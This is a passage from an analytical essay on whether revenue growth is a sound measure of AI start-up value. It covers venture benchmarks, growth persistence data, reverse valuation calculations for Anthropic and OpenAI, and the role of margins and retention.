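In a boom, however, some of those customers may only be spending trial budgets. N47 points out that businesses under pressure to adopt a new technology will experiment with it, but keep using it only if it continues to benefit them. Suppose two start-ups grow at the same rate to $2 million of yearly revenue, each through genuine sales to 40 customers. The first start-up's customers depend on its product, while the second's are buying because their managers told them to try something with AI this year.

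Investors could normally tell them apart by waiting, but they now decide very early. *What "Working" Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025) covers AI companies that the writers' venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had met over 18 months. The median company selling to businesses raised its Series A nine months after it began to charge. By then, even a customer who signed a one-year contract on the first day would not have had to decide whether to renew. Moore and Andrusko acknowledge that they often have at most 12 months of usage and retention data at this stage, and they expect investors in later rounds to be stricter.

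They describe another way a short record can mislead. A third of the consumer companies in their sample had raised significant funding to train their own models, and many of these saw revenue jump after a new model came out and then level off until the next one. A growth rate measured across a release is therefore a poor predictor of growth in the months that follow.

Revenue growth shows that customers will pay, and it is better evidence than a forecast. But a nine-month-old company can't yet prove that they will pay again.

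### Premise 4: growth changes the price at exit more than anything else

A venture fund's return depends on the price of its shares at exit. Graham explains that funds don't take a share of profits instead because the people who control a private company can easily divert its money to themselves, for example by buying overpriced parts from another company they own. When founders are rewarded through a higher share price, they can't get rich without making their investors rich too.

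A company with $10 million of revenue that grows by 30 percent a year will have revenue of 10 × 1.3⁵, or $37.1 million, after five years. If it then sells at 8 times its revenue, the price will be $297 million. A second company starts with the same revenue and sells at the same multiple after five years, but doubles its revenue every year. Its revenue will be 10 × 2⁵, or $320 million, and it will sell for $2.56 billion. The table shows how the first company's price changes when one input changes at a time.

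| Change to the first company | Revenue in year five | Price at 8 times revenue, unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37.1 million | $297 million |
| Starting revenue doubles to $20 million | $74.3 million | $594 million |
| Multiple doubles to 16 | $37.1 million | $594 million |
| Growth rate doubles to 60% a year | $104.9 million | $839 million |
| Growth rate rises to 100% a year | $320 million | $2.56 billion |

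Doubling the starting revenue or the multiple doubles the price, because each enters the calculation once, while growth enters it five times. The first company, growing at 30 percent a year, would need a buyer willing to pay 69 times revenue to sell for $2.56 billion.

The same calculation explains why investors accept very high multiples now. Among the investors Gompers and colleagues surveyed, those who set a target for yearly returns want 31 percent on average. At a rounded 30 percent, the slower company is worth $80 million today, or 8 times its current revenue, and the faster one is worth about $690 million, or 69 times. An investor can pay 69 times revenue for the faster company and still earn 30 percent a year if a later buyer pays 8 times its revenue at that point. The buyer may well pay more, since, as Graham notes, a fast-growing start-up can threaten the companies that might buy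 it.

The large number at the bottom of the table depends on five doublings in a row. If growth fades early, most of the gap between the two companies can disappear. The table also holds the multiple fixed, but in practice a buyer in year five will look at what the company can earn from then on, including whether it has become profitable.

Over longer periods, other inputs come to matter about as much as growth. Peterson calculates how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify its May 2026 price of $965 billion. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year and the company ends up keeping 25 percent of revenue as free cash, revenue has to grow by 41 percent a year for ten years, to $1.47 trillion. If the company keeps 40 percent, it needs only $879 billion, or growth of about 34 percent a year. If investors accept a 10 percent return and the company keeps 25 percent, it needs $638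 billion, or growth of about 30 percent a year. Growth still matters a great deal, but a higher margin or a lower required return can make up for much of it. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for a fund that will sell in five years at a multiple of revenue, and weaker for durable value.

### What investors say and what they pay for

Investors rarely mention growth when they explain their own decisions. Gompers and colleagues asked firms which factors matter in choosing an investment, and the growth rate was not on the list. The management team came first, named by 95 percent of firms, followed by business model (83 percent), product (74 percent) and market (68 percent). Forty-seven percent chose the team as the single most important factor.

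Growth enters indirectly when investors set a price. The exit they anticipate has the most influence on valuation, and 86 percent of firms called it important. Comparable companies came next, at 80 percent. An investor needs some idea of future growth to estimate an exit, and would normally pick comparable companies that are growing at a similar pace. About half of the firms also use a cruder rule, in which they decide how much to invest and what share of the company they want, and these determine the valuation. A firm that wants 20 percent for $10 million values the company at $50 million without using a growth rate or a forecast.

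The survey has limitations. Gompers and colleagues submitted the paper in 2017, before the AI boom, and recruited many respondents through the alumni lists of three business schools. Investors may also say "team" when they are reacting to growth, because founders look excellent when their revenue has just tripled.

Prices give some further evidence that investors value growth. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The Cloud 100 Benchmarks Report 2025* (2025) covers an older list of leading private software companies, on which AI companies were valued at an average of 24 times revenue and the others at 19 times. AI companies tend to have lower margins than other software companies, so the higher valuations look like a premium for growth, although investors may have been paying extra for anything to do with AI.

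On the AI 100 the average multiple is 57, and the average company increased its ARR by 480 percent in a year. Buchanan divides 57 by 4.8 to get an adjusted multiple of 12, and compares it with an unadjusted 20 for the 2025 software list. A fairer comparison would include another year of growth for both lists. If the AI companies grew by 480 percent again, their revenue would be 5.8 times as large, and the current price would be about 10 times that revenue. Companies on the software list have historically grown by 55 to 100 percent a year, so 20 times current revenue would be about 10 to 13 times next year's. By this rough calculation, investors pay about the same for next year's revenue in both groups, provided that the AI companies repeat their 480 percent growth. If they grew at their median rate of 275 percent instead, investors would be paying about 15 times next year's revenue.

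None of these comparisons separates growth from margins, because fast growth, low margins and the AI label tend to occur together. One case suggests that investors value companies less when their margins are poor. *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly* notes that Cursor, an AI coding tool, raised money at a valuation of only about 20 times revenue despite very fast growth, and mentions a rumour that serving its customers cost more than they paid.

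### How the benchmark rose

Graham's 2012 benchmark of 5 to 7 percent growth a week applied to brand-new companies. For older software companies, investors adopted the rule "triple, triple, double, double, double". Under this rule, a company with $2 million of annual recurring revenue should reach $6 million, $18 million, $36 million, $72 million and $144 million over the next five years, an average growth rate of 135 percent a year. N47 says the rule came from the growth records of companies that had become unicorns.

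First-year revenue then rose sharply. Moore and Andrusko recall that $1 million of ARR in the first year used to be a common mark of the best start-ups selling to businesses. In their 2025 sample, the median company selling to businesses passed $2 million, and the median consumer company reached $4.2 million. A few months later, in *State of AI*, Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues (2025) divided Bessemer's successful AI companies into two tiers. "Shooting Stars" have $3 million of ARR in their first year and $103 million in their fourth. "Supernovas" have $40 million in their first year and $125 million in their second.

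By February 2026, Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst was saying that "Going from $1M to $3M to $9M is not interesting" (quoted in Walker, 2026, *Revenue Growth That Impressed VCs in 2021 No Longer Cuts It*). Those two triplings are the first two steps of the old rule, which some investors start from $1 million. An a16z investor had gone further in October 2025. He said his firm used to be impressed by $2 million of ARR in three months and now expected it within ten days. Walker (2025) took this partly as provocation in *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand*.

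| Date | Benchmark | Companies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5–7% a week is good, 10% exceptional | Start-ups in Y Combinator's programme |
| Before the AI boom | $2 million to $144 million of ARR in five years | Companies that became unicorns |
| June 2025 | More than $2 million of ARR in the first year | Companies a16z had spent significant time with |
| August 2025 | $3 million in year one and $103 million in year four, or $40 million and then $125 million | Successful AI companies in Bessemer's portfolio data |
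| February 2026 | $1 million to $100 million in three years | The "best" companies, in Walker's description |
| November 2026 | ARR growth of 275% a year (median) | The AI 100 |

Investors chose nearly all of these companies, often because they were growing. Bessemer Venture Partners and Newcomer's *The AI 100* (2026) calls the selection "part art, part science" and names revenue and valuation among the criteria. A founder can therefore learn very little about how fast AI companies grow in general from a median growth rate of 275 percent on such a list. The figures are also not always reliable. Buchanan's summary of how quickly companies reached $100 million of ARR includes Cursor twice, at about 12 months and at about 20.

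Less selective data show much more modest growth. In Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026), AI companies with less than $20 million of annualised revenue grew faster than other start-ups during 2025. Above $20 million, the median AI company grew by 27 to 30 percent a year, about the same as other companies of its size. Only the top tenth at that stage grew exceptionally fast.

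Walker, who analyses start-up data at Carta, thinks the highest demands come from a small group of funds. He estimates that at least 95 percent of venture funds are not "mega-funds" like Taneja's, and says many of these other funds will still back a company with good growth and real margins. That may not help a founder who needs a very large round, because only the mega-funds can supply one.

### A check on Y Combinator's companies

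Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, told CNBC that the companies in its winter 2025 group had together grown by 10 percent a week, and that this had never happened before. *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly* attempts to test such claims from outside. Its author was considering founding another company and wanted to know whether AI had shortened the wait for an exit.

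The author listed all Y Combinator companies and used an AI model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to search the web for each company's valuation one year, two years and so on after the programme. The author then converted the valuations to June 2025 dollars, checked a random sample, and verified the 20 highest by hand. The author counted companies from 2023 onwards as belonging to the AI era, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

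| | One year after the programme | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation, groups before 2023 | $13.3 million | $46.1 million |
| Average valuation, groups from 2023 on | $7.9 million | $13.3 million |
| Recent companies as a share of those with data | 34% | 16% |
| Recent companies among the top 20 | 1 | 1 |

If recent companies had done as well as older ones, about seven should have been in the one-year top 20 and about three in the two-year list. Chance alone would put one or none in the two-year list roughly 15 percent of the time, so that shortfall is weak evidence that recent companies did worse. The shortfall in the one-year list would occur by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time.

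The cause was probably something other than chance, but not necessarily slow growth. Half of the companies in the two-year top 20 went through the programme between 2019 and 2021, so investors priced many of them during or near the boom of 2021, when money was cheap. Y Combinator has also expanded its groups to around ten times the size of the one that included Airbnb, which pulls down the average. Many of the most successful AI start-ups, including Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey, never went through the programme. The author acknowledges most of these problems and trusts the top-20 lists more than the averages, because small companies' valuations are often not public.

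The check's larger limitation is that it measures valuations, whereas Tan was talking about weekly growth during a three-month programme, so both can be right. A company growing 10 percent a week roughly triples in 12 weeks, but that growth is a poor guide to its price two years later. Tan also didn't specify what was growing. Data from the payments company Stripe show that AI companies do increase their revenue faster than others, and the author suggests that low margins may have kept this from raising their valuations.

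If that explanation is right, it counts against using growth as a simple stand-in for value, because investors would already be paying less for a given amount of AI revenue. The check can't confirm the explanation, but it does make it hard to believe that AI has raised the value of start-ups across the board.

### Anthropic's rising price and falling multiple

The table compares growth and price for a single company. The first three rows use the funding announcements that Peterson collected. The last row uses the run rate at the end of October and Anthropic's IPO price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

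| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | At most 36.6 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27.1 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | At most 20.5 |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | About $81 billion | 18.5 |

Between September and May the run rate rose roughly ninefold and the valuation about fivefold. Investors clearly responded to growth, but they paid less for each dollar of revenue in each successive round, even as growth sped up. The run rate rose 2.8-fold in the six months or so before the February round, and then 3.4-fold in about three months.

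The company's size seems a likelier reason for the falling multiple than weak margins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares, rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to plus 19 percent in the second. A company with $5 billion of revenue can grow tenfold and still be smaller than several existing technology companies, while one with $81 billion would have to become larger than any of them to do the same. Investors who paid 36 times revenue in September were probably counting on some of the growth that had happened by May.

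Even then, a multiple can change a lot without any news about revenue. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, their first day of trading, which valued it at $2.01 trillion. They closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. At the same run rate, the multiple rose from 18.5 to almost 25 and fell back to under 22 within a day.

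Cape Fear Advisors shows how much a $2 trillion valuation of Anthropic depends on near-term growth. It calculated a buyer's yearly return over ten years, assuming that after the first year Anthropic matches the best decade of Google's owner, Alphabet. Anthropic's short history is compatible with revenue next year of either $82 billion or $193 billion. The buyer would earn 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year with the lower figure, less than from a government bond, and 11.4 to 13.9 percent with the higher one.

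### The precedent of web traffic

Investors have relied on an easily counted measure before, when they compared early internet companies by visitor numbers. *The Eyeballs Have It* (Trueman, Wong and Zhang, 2000) found no significant positive link between internet companies' share prices and their net profit, but visitor numbers and page views did help to explain the prices.

That result shows what investors were paying for, but it can't show that they were right, because a share price reflects only buyers' beliefs about the company's future cash.

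The four premises applied to web traffic almost as well as they apply to revenue. A few sites were going to dominate, the leading sites had grown quickly, outsiders could count visits, and a site that doubled its audience every year would soon have an enormous one. But more visitors did not reliably bring more paying customers. A site that investors valued at $100 per visitor could spend $10 on advertising to attract another visitor and appear to gain $90, even if that person never bought anything.

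Revenue is a better proxy because customers have to pay. But a company can still inflate its revenue by charging less than its product costs to provide. If it spends a dollar on computing and sells it for 90 cents, it loses 10 cents, but an investor who values the company at 24 times revenue will value it $21.60 higher.

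## How long fast growth lasts

The $2.56 billion price in the last section's example depended on a company doubling its revenue five years in a row. An investor who has seen only the first doubling has to guess how much of that growth will continue. Growth persistence, which investors often call "growth endurance", is the fraction of one year's growth rate that a company keeps in the next year. A company that grows by 100 percent this year and 70 percent next year has a persistence of 70 percent.

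Each company in the table starts with $10 million of revenue, doubles it in the first year, and sells for 8 times its revenue after five years.

| Growth persistence | Yearly growth rates | Revenue in year five | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | $320 million | $2.56 billion |
| 80% | 100, 80, 64, 51, 41 | $126 million | $1.01 billion |
| 70% | 100, 70, 49, 34, 24 | $84 million | $675 million |
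| 43% | 100, 43, 18, 8, 3 | $38 million | $303 million |

After one year, investors could not tell these companies apart by revenue. In the earlier example, an investor who wanted a 30 percent annual return could pay about $690 million for a company, assuming that it would keep doubling. If its persistence is 70 percent instead, the investor sells for $675 million five years later, at a loss. At 43 percent persistence, the company is worth about as much as one that grew by a steady 30 percent a year.

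Fading growth also limits how large a company can get. With a persistence of 70 percent, this company's revenue would never exceed about $144 million. To become very large, its growth would have to fade much more slowly, or it would have to find new sources of growth.

### Persistence among listed companies

The longest record comes from *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003), which studied American listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. It measured sales and profit per share, with dividends reinvested, to show what an investor who held one share would have seen.

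Over one year, one company in fifty increased its sales by more than 122 percent. Over ten years, one in fifty increased them by more than 27.6 percent a year, one in ten by more than 18 percent, and the median company by 10.2 percent.

Chan and colleagues then counted the companies that grew faster than the median several years in a row. If each year were a coin toss, about 3.1 percent of companies would do this for five years and 0.1 percent for ten.

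| Share of surviving companies with above-median growth every year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, all companies | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Profit, all companies | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Sales, technology companies | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Profit, technology companies | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 0.1% |

A company's past sales growth helps to predict its future sales growth. Among companies that had beaten the median for sales growth three years in a row and survived another three, 23 percent beat it in all three of the later years, compared with the 12.5 percent expected by chance. Profit growth hardly persists at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep its sales growing by cutting prices, entering new markets or offering customers easier credit, but that doing so is likely to shrink its margins.

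So investors have some reason to expect a company with fast-growing revenue to keep growing faster than others, and much less reason to expect its profit to follow. But the study doesn't show how long an AI start-up's growth will last, because it covers listed companies, ends in 1998, and counts growth above the median as a success, which is a very low bar for a venture fund. It also leaves out companies that disappeared, so the real odds of sustained growth were probably worse.

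### Private software and AI companies

Investors have long used 70 percent as a rule of thumb for growth persistence in private software companies. D'Onofrio and Ding report in *Scaling to $100 Million* that persistence was about 70 percent among the private cloud software companies Bessemer had backed and about 80 percent among listed ones. Growth averaged nearly 200 percent a year for companies with $1 million to $10 million of ARR and 60 percent for those above $50 million. The fastest growers rarely became laggards, and some market leaders kept growing by adding a second product when the first slowed. The data run from 2010 to mid-2021, and D'Onofrio (2021) notes that the companies are not a random sample of the private market.

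Growth looks much less persistent in more recent data. ChartMogul's *The Slow Decay of Growth (and how to avoid it)* covers more than 700 private software companies that grew by at least 20 percent in 2024. The median company kept 43 percent of its growth rate in 2025, as growth fell from 65 percent to 28 percent. Companies in the top quarter kept at least 80 percent of their rate, and only 18 percent of all the companies matched or raised theirs.

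Very fast growers often slowed abruptly:

| Growth in 2024 | Share that grew by at least 100% in 2025 | Share that grew by less than 25% or shrank |
|---|---|---|
| 100–149% | 18.5% | 32.1% |
| 150–199% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| 200% or more | 35.6% | 32.7% |

If the 18.5 percent chance of doubling again applied every year, only about one in 850 companies that doubled once would reach five doublings in a row. The true share is probably higher, because companies that have doubled three times are likely to be better than average. Even so, five doublings are a poor central forecast for a company that has doubled once.

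The 43 percent may be too pessimistic for a typical venture-backed company. ChartMogul included businesses with as little as $10,000 of monthly revenue, and it selected companies that had just had a good year, some of them merely through luck. Bessemer's 70 percent is too optimistic, since it comes from companies that a leading venture firm picked, in years when money was mostly cheap. I expect most start-ups that investors compete to fund to fall between the two.

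AI companies are too new to provide a reliable figure for how long their own fast growth lasts. High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* gives 2025 growth rates by company size. Companies built around AI grew by 110 percent a year at $1 million to $5 million of ARR, 90 percent at $5 million to $20 million, and 60 percent in the next band. Other software companies grew by 40, 33 and 35 percent in the same bands. The AI companies' lead narrows from 70 percentage points to 25 as size increases, although the figures compare different companies at each size rather than following the same ones as they grow.

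Standard Metrics found that AI companies' lead in growth also comes and goes. Among companies with $1 million to $20 million of revenue, the median AI company grew by 73 percent in the year to late 2025, and the median of the others grew by 39 percent. AI companies had also led earlier, but that lead disappeared for 18 months before the current one began. Standard Metrics thinks waves of spending by business customers explain this better than any lasting advantage of AI companies. It leaves open whether today's small AI companies will keep their lead once their revenue passes $20 million. Above that level, the two medians are nearly equal, but most of the larger companies date from before the current AI boom, so they may be a poor guide to how today's small ones will grow.

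Customer losses are one reason to expect some of this growth to fade. Poyar's *The AI churn wave* reports that software companies with low revenue retention were three times as likely to be shrinking as to be growing quickly.

### Whether growth turns into profit

A common defence of unprofitable growth is that profit will come once the company is large. Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, tested this on two large sets of companies, one Australian and one Swedish. They sorted the companies into four groups by whether growth and profitability were high or low, then checked which group each company was in one to three years later.

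Companies that started with high profit and low growth were much more likely to reach high levels of both than companies that started with high growth and low profit. The second group more often ended up low on both. *Is “Grow Your Business Fast at All Cost” a Sound Strategy?*, from Davidsson's university, QUT, offers an explanation. A small company that makes a good profit probably has something customers value above its cost, while a company without that advantage has to attract customers with low prices and expensive marketing.

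Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin repeated the study in *Questioning the Growth Dogma* (2022), using data from 2011 to 2019 on more than 650,000 companies, close to 40 percent of all small and medium-sized companies in the European Union. IÉSEG's *Growth or profitability* (2022) reports that companies that put profit first were 2.5 times as likely to end up with both high growth and high profit. QUT adds that the pattern held in each of 28 countries and over gaps of one to seven years, and says the question is settled.

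That goes too far, because a similar pattern could appear even if growth had no effect on profit. Suppose every company has a 50 percent chance of high growth each year, and 80 percent of companies stay in the same half of the profit ranking. Then 40 percent of the profitable slow growers would reach the group with both high growth and high profit (80 percent × 50 percent), compared with 10 percent of the unprofitable fast growers (20 percent × 50 percent). The studies give good reason to doubt that growth usually brings profit, but they are weaker evidence that a particular company would do better if it put profit first.

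Most of these companies are also ordinary small businesses that would never seek venture capital. Ben-Hafaïedh told IÉSEG that some companies do become profitable by growing, especially in new markets where the winner takes nearly everything. Many AI investors believe they are in such a market. QUT points to a study of biotech companies that found the same pattern as Davidsson's, so the result isn't confined to shops and builders. However, a venture fund can still make money from rare exceptions.

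### Slack and Atlassian

Slower growth can create as much value as fast growth if it lasts longer. When the software company Salesforce announced that it would buy Slack, a workplace messaging company, Slack and Atlassian, which makes project management software, were each worth about $27 billion. The venture investor Tunguz points out that Slack had taken seven years from its founding to reach $1 billion of yearly revenue, while Atlassian had taken 17.

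Tunguz still prefers the faster route, because money is worth more when it arrives sooner. A venture fund has a stronger reason to prefer a company like Slack, because the fund has to sell its stake within about a decade. An owner without that deadline might have been just as happy with Atlassian, particularly if the slower route needed less outside money.

The comparison involves only two companies, both successful, and Slack's price was what one buyer was willing to pay for the whole company. The comparison shows that a slower-growing company is not necessarily worth less, but it does not show how often slow growers do as well as Atlassian.

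Share prices also depend on how long investors expect growth to last. *Revenue Durability is Failing in the Age of AI* (OnlyCFO, 2026) reports that growth at Bill.com, a payments software company, fell from 90 percent in 2021 to 12 percent, and that its revenue multiple dropped from sixth to 51st among listed software companies. Atlassian's growth has held up fairly well, but it has lost ground with investors because they fear that AI will eventually take its customers. Meritech's *Time’s Up for SaaS (Grow Faster or Vanish)* gives a similar example in ServiceNow, which grows by more than 20 percent a year and renews 98 percent of its customers but trades at only 7 times ARR.

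### The growth that OpenAI and Anthropic need

How much persistence do the prices of the largest AI companies require? The equation behind Peterson's reverse calculation, written for a ten-year forecast, is:

λP = Σ Rₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

This is the standard valuation formula, with each year's cash written as revenue times a cash margin. The last term is the terminal value. Rₜ is revenue in year t. Revenue grows at a constant rate from R₀ today to R₁₀, the unknown, in year ten.

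| Input | Meaning | Value in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| P | Valuation at the funding round | $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic |
| λ | Share of that price that the business's cash must justify | 1 |
| R₀ | Starting yearly revenue | $24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic |
| mₜ | Free cash as a share of revenue | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% in year ten |
| r | Discount rate | 15% |
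| g | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| q | Weight given to cash after year ten | 1 |

Only the valuations and starting revenues come from company announcements. Peterson assumes the rest.

In this model, OpenAI's $852 billion valuation requires revenue to grow by 49 percent a year for ten years, from $24 billion to $1.32 trillion. In the first year, revenue would rise to about $36 billion, and a cash margin of −6.5 percent would mean a loss of $2.3 billion. Free cash would turn positive in year three and reach $330 billion in year ten, when the margin would be 25 percent. If free cash then grew by 2 percent a year for ever, the cash from later years would be worth 330 × 1.02/0.13, or about $2.6 trillion, at the end of year ten. Dividing by 1.15¹⁰ to discount it at 15 percent a year gives about $640 billion today, or three-quarters of the valuation.

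The table gives the revenue each company would need in year ten under other assumptions, with the yearly growth rate in brackets.

| Change from the reference case | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.32 trillion (49%) | $1.47 trillion (41%) |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion (37%) | $638 billion (30%) |
| Final cash margin of 40% | $797 billion (42%) | $879 billion (34%) |
| Both of these | $347 billion (31%) | $386 billion (23%) |
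| No positive free cash until year seven | $1.44 trillion (51%) | $1.63 trillion (43%) |
| Cash after year ten counts for half | $2.17 trillion (57%) | $2.39 trillion (48%) |

Delaying cash by several years matters less than halving the value of what comes after year ten. But the early losses could be much larger than Peterson's reference case assumes. That case has OpenAI generating a net $14.6 billion over its first five years, whereas the *Financial Times* reported that the company projected a $278 billion deficit for 2026 to 2030. Spreading that deficit over the first five years raises the required revenue to $1.63 trillion.

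Even the easiest case requires growth that appears to be very rare by historical standards. Of the listed companies that Chan and colleagues studied, only one in fifty kept up growth of at least 27.6 percent a year for ten years. Among large companies, one in fifty kept up at least 22 percent. The comparison is rough because they measured sales per share, while Peterson uses total revenue.

Still, assuming constant growth may make the task look harder than it is for a company now growing much faster. Anthropic could also get from $47 billion to $1.47 trillion in ten years by growing 144 percent in the first year and then keeping 70 percent of the previous year's growth rate each year. With ChartMogul's median persistence of 43 percent, it would need to grow by about 360 percent in the first year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion in October, so 144 percent growth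 in the first year is well within reach. Keeping 70 percent of its growth rate each year would be harder, because almost no company of that size has done it.

### What a new run rate adds

When Peterson also doubled the starting revenue and changed nothing else, the revenue required in year ten fell by only 2 to 3 percent. Starting revenue mostly affects the early years, when the companies keep little or no cash, and the valuation depends mainly on what they earn much later.

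Current revenue still matters. Doubling starting revenue lowers the required growth rate from 49 to about 39 percent for OpenAI and from 41 to about 31 percent for Anthropic. But revenue changes much less than that in any one month. Anthropic's run rate rose about 14 percent in October, and raising its starting revenue by that much would lower its required growth rate from 41 to about 39 percent. Changing the discount rate from 15 to 10 percent lowers that rate by 11 percentage points.

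A new run rate is therefore most useful as evidence of how long growth will last. A good month matters more if the revenue came from customers finding new uses for a product than if the same amount came from a holiday or a one-off order.

Higher prices can also cancel the benefit of higher revenue. The table applies Peterson's equation to later figures. The "demanding" case uses a discount rate of 15 percent and a final cash margin of 25 percent, and the "easy" case uses 10 and 40 percent.

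| Company and date | Valuation | Starting revenue | Growth needed, demanding case | Growth needed, easy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 41% | 23% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 40% | 22% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 49% | 31% |
| OpenAI, December 2026 (target) | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 44% | 26% |

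Anthropic added $34 billion to its run rate between May and the IPO, but an investor who bought at the IPO needs almost the same ten years of growth as one who bought in May.

Peterson's exercise gives the conditions that would justify a price, but not how likely they are or what investors actually believed, so it can't show whether either company is overpriced. It also takes as given the headline valuations and each company's own way of counting revenue. Peterson considers income from sources such as drug royalties or stakes in other businesses as well. This income could support part of the price, but its terms are mostly secret.

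### Slowdowns and accelerations in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 47 percent between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown mainly on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

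The slow quarter was excellent by the standard of Peterson's reference case, since its 47 percent growth exceeded the 41 percent that Anthropic would need in a whole year. But growth persisted poorly, falling to a third of the previous quarter's rate. If the rate fell by the same proportion in each later quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year. The run rate was already $81 billion at the end of October and rising by 14 percent a month, close to the third quarter's pace, so growth seems to have stopped fading that quickly.

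Anthropic reportedly expects a large slowdown. Peterson cites a Reuters report from August that the company forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Reaching that from October's run rate would take growth of roughly 70 percent a year. That is still far above the average growth rate the valuation requires, but the forecast covers only the first two years of a ten-year calculation.

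OpenAI's growth has recently stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company has also lowered the valuation it is seeking from about $1.4 trillion in September to $1.25 trillion.

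Two flat months are weak evidence about growth over the next ten years. At 44 percent a year, revenue of $50 billion would have grown to only about $53 billion in two months, and OpenAI had roughly doubled its revenue since March. The shortfall against its own plan is more worrying, because the company presumably knew about its coming products and seasonal patterns when it made the plan, and it has to commit to computing power based on such forecasts.

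Some AI companies have grown faster as they got larger. 中财网's *AI初创公司收入加速狂飙 最快4个月ARR翻倍* (2026), a Chinese report on accelerating start-ups, gives the example of Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. Its annualised revenue took about five months to double from $500 million to $1 billion, and then four months to pass $2 billion. Sierra, which makes customer service agents, took seven quarters to reach $100 million of ARR and two more to add another $100 million. Growth at Gusto, an older company that sells payroll and staffing software, has accelerated for five quarters in a row, with yearly revenue above $1 billion.

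Other cases on the same list depend on confusing a growth rate with an amount of growth. Glean, which makes AI search software for businesses, went from $100 million to $200 million of ARR in nine months, then to $300 million in another six. It added the same amount in less time, but its annualised growth rate fell from about 152 percent to 125 percent. That is a persistence of a little over 80 percent, which would still put Glean in the top quarter of ChartMogul's companies.

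## What growth leaves out: margins, retention and dependence on others

A company can double its revenue every few months while spending more to serve its customers than they pay, and those customers may leave within a year. Its growth rate would look the same as that of a company with loyal, profitable customers. To tell the two apart, an investor needs to know how much of each sale the company keeps, how long customers keep paying, and whether a single customer or supplier could ruin the business.

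### Two companies with the same growth rate

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If a company takes in $100 and spends $40 on computing and customer support, its gross margin is 60 percent. The remaining $60 has to pay for research, salespeople and offices before there is any profit.

Revenue retention is the share of last year's revenue that the same customers still pay this year. Suppose customers paid $100 last year. Since then, cancellations and cuts removed $30, and the customers who stayed added $20. Gross retention, which ignores the additions, is 70 percent, and net retention, which includes them, is 90 percent. Stripe's *Net revenue retention (NRR)* calls the net figure more comprehensive, but it can hide the loss of many customers if a few others spend much more.

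Both companies in this hypothetical comparison grew their revenue from $10 million to $40 million in a year, and neither sells more to its existing customers over time.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 300% | 300% |
| Gross margin | 80% | 25% |
| Revenue retention | 90% | 50% |
| New business needed to stand still next year | $4 million | $20 million |
| Future gross profit from existing customers | $320 million | $20 million |

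The last row comes from a short formula:

Gross profit from existing customers = revenue × gross margin ÷ (1 − retention)

B's customers pay $40 million this year and half as much each year after that, for a total approaching $80 million. B keeps a quarter of that, or $20 million, as gross profit. A's customers eventually pay $400 million, and A keeps four-fifths, or $320 million. At 10 times revenue, investors would value each company at $400 million. Gross profit from existing customers would cover 80 percent of that price for A and only 5 percent for B.

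The formula leaves out discounting, which would lower A's figure more than B's because A's cash arrives later. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, A's figure falls to $147 million and B's to $18 million, so A's is about 8 times B's instead of 16. The formula also assumes that customers leave at the same rate every year, but the least committed usually leave first. If B lost half its revenue in the first year and only a tenth of the remainder in each later year, its existing customers would be worth $60 million before discounting. That is three times the formula's figure for B, but still far less than A's.

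Weak retention is hard to notice in a company growing this fast. To quadruple again, A would have to sell $124 million of new business and B $140 million, only 13 percent more. But just to avoid shrinking, B would have to sell five times as much new business as A. Investors who watch only the growth rate may therefore not discover B's problem until its growth stops.

### Margins on AI products

Once a company has written an accounting program, serving another customer costs very little. But an AI product uses computing power every time somebody asks it a question, so its costs rise with use. On a flat subscription of $20 a month, a light user might use $3 of computing and a heavy one $60. According to State of AI's *The Problem With ARR* (2026), a gross margin of 75 percent used to be the mark of a healthy software business.

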